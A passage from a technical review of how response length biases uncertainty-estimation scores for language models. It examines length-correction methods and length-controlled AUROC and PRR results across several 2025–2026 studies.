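Whether to normalize for length matters less for some other scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tried length normalization inside its own score, UMPIRE, and found small changes in no consistent direction. With normalization, the score loses part of its theoretical interpretation, because the normalized values are no longer the probabilities with which the model samples its responses.

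### The better choice depends on the task

In an appendix to *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin and colleagues make the comparison missing from the G-NLL study, giving PRRs for both the summed score and the mean negative log-probability of the same outputs. The translation figures below are averages over 24 model-dataset combinations, and the others are averages over two models.

| Task and quality measure | Summed score | Mean negative log-probability |
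|---|---|---|
| Translation, COMET | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Translation, MetricX | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| News summaries (XSum), AlignScore | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Averaging helps most in translation, where length is only weakly related to quality. The summed score does better in mathematics, where longer solutions are wrong more often. Neither formula is right for every task, because each builds in a fixed effect of length.

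### Subtracting the expected score

UNCERTAINTY-LINE estimates the effect of length from data. The user first collects outputs from the model on the task, without labels, and fits a straight line to their uncertainty scores:

expected score = a·L + b

For each new answer, the corrected score is the residual, which is the raw score minus the score expected at that length. Suppose a = 0.12 and b = 0.5.

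| | 10-token answer | 40-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Expected score | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Corrected score | +0.3 | −0.8 |

The 40-token answer looks less reliable on the raw score. The correction reverses the order, because the long answer scores lower than most answers of its length and the short one scores higher than most of its length.

Dividing by length would also reverse the order here, with averages of 0.20 and 0.11. But the two methods give different results for answers that are typical for their length. Answers scoring 1.7 and 5.3 both have a corrected score of 0, while their averages are 0.17 and 0.13. The expected score divided by length is a + b/L, so if b is positive, averaging overcorrects and makes a typical short answer look less reliable than a typical long one. Vashurin and colleagues therefore apply their correction to averaged scores too.

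The correction removes the trend in the average score, but not differences in spread between lengths. If the tokens' contributions vary independently, the spread of a summed score grows with the square root of the length. Corrected scores would then vary about twice as much among 40-token answers as among 10-token answers, and long answers would be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. A system that rejects only the answers with the highest scores would still reject mostly long ones. Dividing each residual by the typical spread at its length would reduce this problem.

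### Putting the quality trend back

If long answers really are worse, removing the whole trend discards useful information. For summaries and mathematics, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, this time to labelled outputs, which predicts quality from length:

expected quality = d·L + g

corrected score = raw score − (a·L + b) − (d·L + g)

The correction subtracts expected quality because high quality should mean low uncertainty. Continuing the example, suppose expected quality is 0.9 − 0.01L, which is 0.8 at 10 tokens and 0.5 at 40. The corrected scores are then −0.5 and −1.3. The long answer still looks more reliable, but the gap narrows from 1.1 to 0.8.

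The formula adds quantities with different units. Quality here runs from 0 to 1, while a summed score can vary by many nats. Unless the user first puts both on a common scale, the quality trend will have less effect on scores that vary more widely.

The table shows how much the correction changes PRR on average. The translation columns use only the first formula, and the other two include the quality trend.

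| Score | Translation (COMET) | Translation (MetricX) | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Mean negative log-probability | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Monte Carlo entropy | +0.07 | +0.16 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Normalized Monte Carlo entropy | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Lexical dissimilarity of samples | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

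Under COMET, the summed score improves in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and translation dataset. The gain is largest for Llama on Finnish–English, where PRR rises from 0.19 to 0.47. Mean token entropy ends up the best of the six scores, and its average rises from 0.43 to 0.52. Lexical dissimilarity hardly changes in translation, as expected, since it depends only weakly on length there.

### A better detector, but not a length control

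The GSM8K gains instead come largely from reversing the direction in which some scores change with length. For Llama, accuracy falls with length with a slope of −0.277 in normalized units. If the correction works as intended, every uncertainty score ends up rising with length at about +0.277. Monte Carlo entropy already has a slope of +0.273, so the correction barely changes it and its PRR stays the same. The summed score starts at +0.418 and doesn't gain either. Only mean negative log-probability and mean token entropy improve, by 0.08 or 0.09. Their slopes start at about −0.1, so the correction changes them from falling with length to rising with it.

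Their gains therefore probably come from using length as a sign of error, whereas they had previously rated long solutions as slightly more reliable. Random numbers contain no information about the answers, but the same procedure would raise their PRR above zero. Subtracting the first line would leave them random, and subtracting expected quality would then make long solutions look less reliable.

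This is fine if the aim is to decide which solutions to check, since length is easy to measure and helps predict quality on GSM8K. But the resulting PRR doesn't show what the original score adds beyond length. That would require a comparison with expected quality alone, using the same labelled data to fit the line, and the published results don't include one. They also compare a score fitted using labels with raw scores that use none.

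### How far to trust the reported gains

The correction assumes a straight-line relation with length. Vashurin and colleagues also tested quadratic and cubic curves on Llama's translations. Under COMET, the summed score's average PRR was 0.46 with a line, 0.49 with a quadratic and 0.48 with a cubic. For mean token entropy, the figures were 0.55, 0.48 and 0.55. A quadratic can always fit the training outputs at least as well as a line, so its poor result for mean token entropy shows a closer fit to the length trend doesn't guarantee better error detection. The straight line did reasonably well, but the comparison covers only translation and doesn't test the quality trends for summaries and mathematics.

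The paper's main results also compare the best of the six raw scores with the best of the six corrected ones, which are often different methods. On Gemma's GSM8K answers, correction raises the result for mean negative log-probability from 0.25 to 0.36. But the best raw score already reached 0.39 and the best corrected one reaches only 0.40, so someone already using the best raw score would gain almost nothing by switching. For translation under COMET, the average gain from the best raw score to the best corrected one is 0.06. Choosing the best scores using the test results also favours those that happened to do well there, so the results for each method are a safer guide.

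The figures for the quality metric XCOMET in those main results are wrong because they repeat the MetricX figures in every cell. In the detailed results in the appendix, the best corrected score improves on the best raw one by an average of 0.05 under XCOMET, compared with 0.03 under MetricX. The mistake therefore understates the average gain, but it also hides some losses. The best corrected score is worse than the best raw one in five of the 24 combinations under XCOMET, all on Finnish or Lithuanian, compared with three under MetricX.

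### Do translation metrics ignore length?

Vashurin and colleagues don't add a quality trend back for translation because they consider the translation metrics "effectively length-invariant". They report near-zero slopes and p-values above 0.05 in most cases, but the p-values in their appendix are below 0.05 for 14 of the 24 Llama slopes and for 45 of the 72 slopes across all three models.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a trend, and many of these slopes are small, around 0.03 in either direction. But on the 2019 German–English data, Llama's COMET score falls with length, with a slope of −0.176. That is less than half as steep as the summed score's slope (+0.447), but nearly four times as steep as the slope of mean negative log-probability (−0.046).

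The metrics can also move in opposite directions as length increases. On Llama's 2019 Russian–English translations, COMET falls slightly (−0.030) and XCOMET rises (+0.090), both with p < 0.05. At least one of these trends must result from how the metric works, unless the two metrics measure different aspects of quality that change differently with length.

*Penalizing Length*, from October 2025, tested for such a bias in quality-estimation metrics, which score a translation without a reference. The researchers took professionally edited translations that they treated as error-free and joined consecutive segments of a document into passages of one to five segments. All six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the one-segment passages in all ten language pairs. On a 100-point scale, MetricX-24 QE scores dropped by 4.0 to 8.0 points and CometKiwi scores by 1.5 to 5.6. A minor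 translation error lowers a score by 4 points on that scale, so the drop in MetricX-24 QE scores was equivalent to one or two minor errors.

The paper traces the MetricX penalty to its training data, in which long error-free translations are rare. Larger versions of the metric weren't reliably less biased. Retraining the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying the prediction by length, reduced the penalty on passages longer than three segments.

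In a second experiment, the researchers compared shorter and longer translations of the same source text, using 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would rate the shorter version higher half the time. MetricX-24 QE did so in 56.4% of cases when translating from English and 51.9% when translating into English, and CometKiwi in 50.4% and 60.4%, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, favored longer translations, rating the shorter version higher in 40.6% and 42.2% of cases. The researchers had first used a reference-based version of MetricX to discard pairs with clearly different scores, which may have removed some of the pairs on which MetricX is most biased.

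The first experiment is closer to the translation data in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, where output length mostly follows source length. However, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* defines quality by comparison with a reference. In *Penalizing Length*, giving MetricX a reference weakened the length penalty but didn't eliminate it, so a smaller bias may remain in the *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* results.

If a metric's scores for long translations are unfairly low, the raw summed score's PRR is too high because that score rises with length, and the benefit of the correction looks too small. COMET scores fall with length in 23 of the 24 combinations. Compared with MetricX, COMET also produces a higher PRR for the raw summed score and a smaller gain from the correction. This fits the explanation, although the two metrics differ in other ways.

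A biased metric would do more harm in the second formula, because the corrected score would include the metric's length bias as if it were a real trend in quality. On XSum, AlignScore rises with length for both models, so the formula lowers the uncertainty of long summaries. If AlignScore rises only because it favours longer text, this makes bad long summaries harder to detect. Fitting the quality trend to human ratings of short and long summaries would avoid relying on the metric.

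## What methods keep once length is controlled

Two studies report AUROCs with and without length control for the same uncertainty scores. *U-Space* tests models that reason before answering, and Li and colleagues test systems in which several agents discuss a question. Both studies grade the extracted final answer by rule or run the code the system wrote, so extra words rarely cause a right answer to be marked wrong. The drops in AUROC below are therefore weak evidence of shared length bias. They measure how much of a score's ability to find errors comes from ranking short right answers ahead of long wrong ones, which a token count can also do.

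### Twelve scores on reasoning models

*U-Space* tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on 1,000 questions from each of MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and TriviaQA, with three responses per question. It compared answers within ten length bins. Its closest precedent is *The Confidence Paradox*, a 2026 paper on diffusion language models by Yansi Li, Gongshen Liu and Zhuosheng Zhang, which defined its length bins by word count.

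The paper's own score, U-Lens, multiplies mean token entropy by a measure of doubt taken from the model's hidden state at the end of its reasoning. The researchers took published lists of words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "unclear", and certainty, such as "undisputed". They found which direction in the hidden states favours each word, then measured how far the final state points toward doubt and away from certainty.

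The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the models and benchmarks. The last three columns show how much controlling for length changes the AUROC on each model.

| Score | Ordinary | Controlled | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.686 | 0.524 | −0.180 | −0.150 | −0.155 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 | −0.100 | −0.070 | −0.113 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.637 | 0.579 | −0.076 | −0.054 | −0.046 |
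| Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 | −0.063 | −0.063 | −0.039 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 | −0.054 | −0.039 | −0.059 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 | −0.117 | −0.031 | +0.016 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 | −0.025 | −0.008 | −0.023 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 | −0.048 | −0.033 | +0.026 |
| DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.661 | −0.047 | −0.033 | +0.027 |
| Mean negative log-probability | 0.669 | 0.653 | −0.024 | −0.042 | +0.017 |
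| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 | −0.022 | −0.039 | +0.018 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 | +0.001 | −0.017 | −0.015 |
| First-token probability | 0.533 | 0.525 | −0.007 | −0.017 | 0.000 |

Controlling for length changes TokUR's result more than that of any other method except length itself. TokUR beats mean token entropy (the paper's "predictive entropy") by 0.023 in the ordinary evaluation but trails it by 0.057 when length is controlled.

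The paper reports that, once length is controlled, P(True), TokUR and SentenceSAR all do worse than mean token entropy in eight of nine comparisons (three models on three metrics). The exception is TokUR on Magistral, on a metric that tracks the error rate among the remaining answers as the system withholds more of the uncertain ones. But only TokUR lost a lead because of the control, since P(True) and SentenceSAR were already behind mean token entropy on every model and metric.

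With length controlled, semantic entropy beats mean token entropy by 0.001, which is less than the variation between random seeds. It is slightly behind on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 and ahead on Magistral. Sampling ten more answers to compute semantic entropy therefore gave no measurable advantage over mean token entropy, which is computed from the original response.

SentenceSAR probably loses AUROC because questions that lead to long reasoning also lead to less certain final answers, and controlling for length removes that shared information. Its loss can't come from summing over the reasoning, as TokUR's can, because SentenceSAR covers only the final answers.

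### Averages that gain from the control

Five scores have a higher AUROC on Magistral once length is controlled: U-Lens, DeepConf, Self-Certainty, mean token entropy and mean negative log-probability. All five include an average over the reasoning, so dilution may explain the rise. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.678 on this model, which means its wrong answers tend to be longer. If an average falls as the reasoning gets longer, it makes many long wrong answers look more reliable than short right ones. Comparing only answers of similar length leaves out those pairs, which raises the AUROC.

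The 0.018 average loss for U-Lens combines losses of 0.048 and 0.033 with a gain of 0.026 on Magistral. In the ordinary evaluation on Magistral, U-Lens reaches only 0.657, less than a token count does. A user who applied one cut-off to the raw score on that model would get this result, not the 0.683 measured with length controlled. The average is even less informative for Self-Certainty, which loses 0.117 on Gemma 4.

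The hidden-state part of U-Lens, used alone, loses 0.042 on average, from 0.710 to 0.669. It comes from a single position and changed only modestly in the padding experiment, but a score with no mechanical link to length can still share information with it. If doubt makes a model reason for longer, both the hidden state and the token count will reflect that doubt.

The researchers also counted the different doubt words in each reasoning trace. When length was controlled, the AUROC of this count fell from 0.559 to 0.521 on Gemma 4, from 0.604 to 0.544 on Qwen3.5 and from 0.634 to 0.586 on Magistral. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that a count of hedging expressions had no useful signal after adjusting for length. The count of different doubt words keeps somewhat more signal, particularly on Magistral, possibly because it grows more slowly with length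 than a count of every occurrence.

### Trained probes on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The main table in *U-Space* leaves out probes trained on correctness labels, but an appendix tests them. One probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, fitted to 256 labelled responses, with another 256 used to choose its settings. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beats U-Lens on all three models even when length is controlled.

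| Model | Probe, ordinary | Probe, controlled | U-Lens, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.710 |
| Magistral | 0.754 | 0.720 | 0.683 |

The probe results come from one random seed and the U-Lens results from three, but gaps of 0.037 to 0.087 are larger than the usual variation between seeds. The paper's finding that U-Lens remains the strongest predictor under length control therefore holds among the methods in its main comparison, but not among all the methods tested.

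The probes do much worse on benchmarks they weren't trained on, where controlling for length can completely change the result. On Gemma 4, a probe trained on TriviaQA and applied to MMLU-Pro has an AUROC of 0.711 without the control, which looks like fairly good transfer. Within length bins, its AUROC is 0.461, worse than chance, so nearly all of its apparent success came from something that varies with length.

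Length can also hide a signal. On Magistral, the probe trained on Omni-MATH has an AUROC of 0.465 on TriviaQA in the ordinary evaluation and 0.621 within length bins. The probe transferred some useful information about errors, but it seems to have also transferred a relation with length that was wrong for the new questions. An ordinary AUROC on a new benchmark can therefore overstate or understate how well a method detects errors.

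### Agents that discuss a question

The 20 settings in Li and colleagues combine two discussion systems, each built on GPT-4o mini or Llama 4 Scout, with five benchmarks covering general knowledge, medicine, programming and mathematics. The simpler version of their score averages the summed scores over the discussion. The full version, UMAS, also adjusts each revised response according to how confident the other agents were in the responses it drew on.

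The last column below gives the share of each score's margin over 0.5 that remains within length quartiles.

| Score | Ordinary | Within quartiles | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.663 | 0.560 | 37% |
| Summed score | 0.621 | 0.584 | 70% |
| CoCoA | 0.625 | 0.587 | 70% |
| Predictive entropy from several samples | 0.617 | 0.611 | 95% |
| Perplexity | 0.560 | 0.579 | 133% |
| Average over the discussion | 0.709 | 0.669 | 81% |
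| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 | 79% |

(CoCoA combines the model's confidence with the agreement among samples. Predictive entropy is a different score here from the single-response average of the same name in *U-Space*.)

In the ordinary evaluation, length alone beats all twelve baseline variants in the paper's main comparison. Only the two scores that use the whole discussion do better. Without the length-only row, which appears in an appendix, a reader could take CoCoA's 0.625 as a sign that it detects uncertainty moderately well, even though a token count finds errors better.

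When length is controlled, the lead of UMAS over the best baseline falls from 0.120 (over CoCoA) to 0.082 (over predictive entropy). The paper's own two scores stay in first and second place, but predictive entropy moves from third to first among the four baselines in the table, so the paper's claim that the ranking doesn't change is true only of the top two places. In a regression that already includes length, predictive entropy raises the AUROC by 0.041 on average, nearly as much as the simpler discussion score (0.044).

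Once length is controlled, the summed score's advantage over perplexity falls from 0.061 to 0.005. This is expected because the two scores rank answers of the same length identically. The remaining gap can only come from length differences within the quartiles and from how the results are pooled. In these systems, summing token log-probabilities rather than averaging them helped because longer responses were wrong more often.

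The quartiles control for length only weakly, since length alone keeps 37% of its margin. If the other scores changed in proportion, a complete control would reduce UMAS's lead to about 0.055. This is a rough extrapolation, since the changes may not be proportional.

A separate test suggests that most of the benefit of using the discussion doesn't depend on length. Li and colleagues rebuilt both scores from log-probabilities averaged per token rather than summed. UMAS fell from 0.745 to 0.700 and the simpler score from 0.709 to 0.677. The simpler score then amounts to perplexity averaged over the discussion, and it is still well above the 0.560 for perplexity on the final response alone.

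The adjustment in UMAS can correct for length in a response's score but reintroduce it through the credibility assigned to other agents. In an example from the paper, an agent answers a biology question correctly with a summed score of 13.05, then repeats the answer in a longer response that scores 41.02. The adjustment reduces the second score to 21.16, so the extra words count for less. But UMAS also calculates the other agents' credibility from their summed scores, which makes an agent that writes more look less credible. This may be why UMAS loses 0.052 under the control, while the simpler average loses only 0.040.

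This study reports no length-controlled result for semantic entropy. Its ordinary AUROC was 0.494 when the researchers compared whole responses and 0.549 when they compared only extracted final answers. They attribute the poor result on whole responses to the grouping step, where the entailment model works poorly on long texts. Length can therefore harm semantic entropy without consistently raising or lowering its values.

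### Refusals on flawed images

The AUROCs in Wang and colleagues are for telling flawed inputs from clean ones, not for detecting errors, but they show how a length control behaves when length has an obvious cause. The table covers flawed images and lists the models in order of how often they refuse to answer questions about them.

| Model | Refusals on flawed images | AUROC of length alone | Best score after control |
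|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 19% | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The performance of response length alone rises almost in step with the refusal rate. On flawed images, length beats semantic entropy for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.78 against 0.67) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.84 against 0.72), as it does for Gemma 4 12B. Across eight models and three kinds of flaw (flawed images, unclear questions, and mismatches between question and image), length beats semantic entropy in 8 of 24 settings.

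Controlled results are generally lower for models that refuse more, probably because controlling for length also removes the signal in the refusals. On unclear questions, length alone separates flawed from clean inputs less well for most models, and the best controlled score stays between 0.72 and 0.85 for all nine models.

These figures favour the uncertainty scores somewhat, because the last column reports whichever sampling-based score did best. With about 150 items of each kind, the AUROCs also have margins of error of 0.04 to 0.07. The 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore consistent with either no remaining signal or a weak one.

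### An estimate for first-token confidence

*The First Token Knows* reports no length-controlled AUROC, but its published numbers allow a rough estimate. Its score has an average AUROC of 0.820 over two question sets and three models, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples.

One can calculate the correlation between length and correctness from the raw and adjusted correlations between confidence and length, the AUROC, and the model's accuracy. The partial-correlation formula then gives the correlation between confidence and correctness at fixed length. Converting this back to an AUROC requires assuming that confidence is normally distributed among both correct and incorrect answers, with the same variance in each group.

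On that assumption, fixing length lowers the AUROC by about 0.01 or less in five of the six combinations. The exception is Mistral on TriviaQA, where it drops from 0.727 to about 0.70. These estimates are rough, because the published correlations have only two decimal places and the adjustment is linear, and they don't replace a controlled test. The same calculation isn't possible for agreement among samples, because the paper doesn't report its correlation with length, so it is unknown whether first-token confidence would keep its lead of 0.027.

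The first-token probability in *U-Space* also barely changes under the control, but this is because it starts at 0.533, close to chance. A reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning, so its probability may carry little information about an answer that comes thousands of tokens later.

### Sorting the methods

| Effect of controlling for length | Scores |
|---|---|
| Large loss | TokUR, SentenceSAR, Feature-Gaps, maximum token entropy, the summed score, CoCoA, both discussion scores |
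| Small loss | Semantic entropy on final answers, predictive entropy from several samples, first-token confidence on short factual answers (estimated) |
| Depends on the model or dataset | Mean token entropy, perplexity, DeepConf, Self-Certainty, U-Lens, trained probes on unfamiliar questions |
| Little signal to lose on reasoning models | P(True), first-token probability |

A large loss shows that the ordinary AUROC overstates how much a method would add for someone who already counts tokens, but the method can still be good. UMAS loses more than any baseline in its study and still comes first within quartiles. Feature-Gaps keeps a higher AUROC after its loss than P(True) had before the control.

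The line between the groups is partly a matter of judgement, because the controls differ in strength. The summed score and CoCoA lose just under 0.04 within quartiles, and would probably lose more with ten bins. Averaged scores could go in the second group if only the mean change mattered, since for most of them it is a loss of less than 0.02 in *U-Space*. But that mean combines losses on two models with gains on the third, so it is a poor guide to the change on another model.

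*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, from May 2026, found no recurring dependence on length. This is consistent with the losses here, because its comparison across length ranges leaves out pairs of short and long answers. As with some other scores, the results for its attention-based score depend on the model.

Li and colleagues, like *U-Space*, tested their own new scores against baselines they ran themselves. *U-Space* limited the room for tuning by using the same rule for all three models to choose in advance which layer's hidden states to read. Li and colleagues tried several ways of averaging over the discussion and found similar results. Neither check replaces a test by an outside group.

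The studies also overlap too little to be checked against each other. Only mean negative log-probability, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, has length-controlled results in both. It loses 0.016 on average in one study and gains 0.020 in the other, but the studies used different models, tasks and text lengths.
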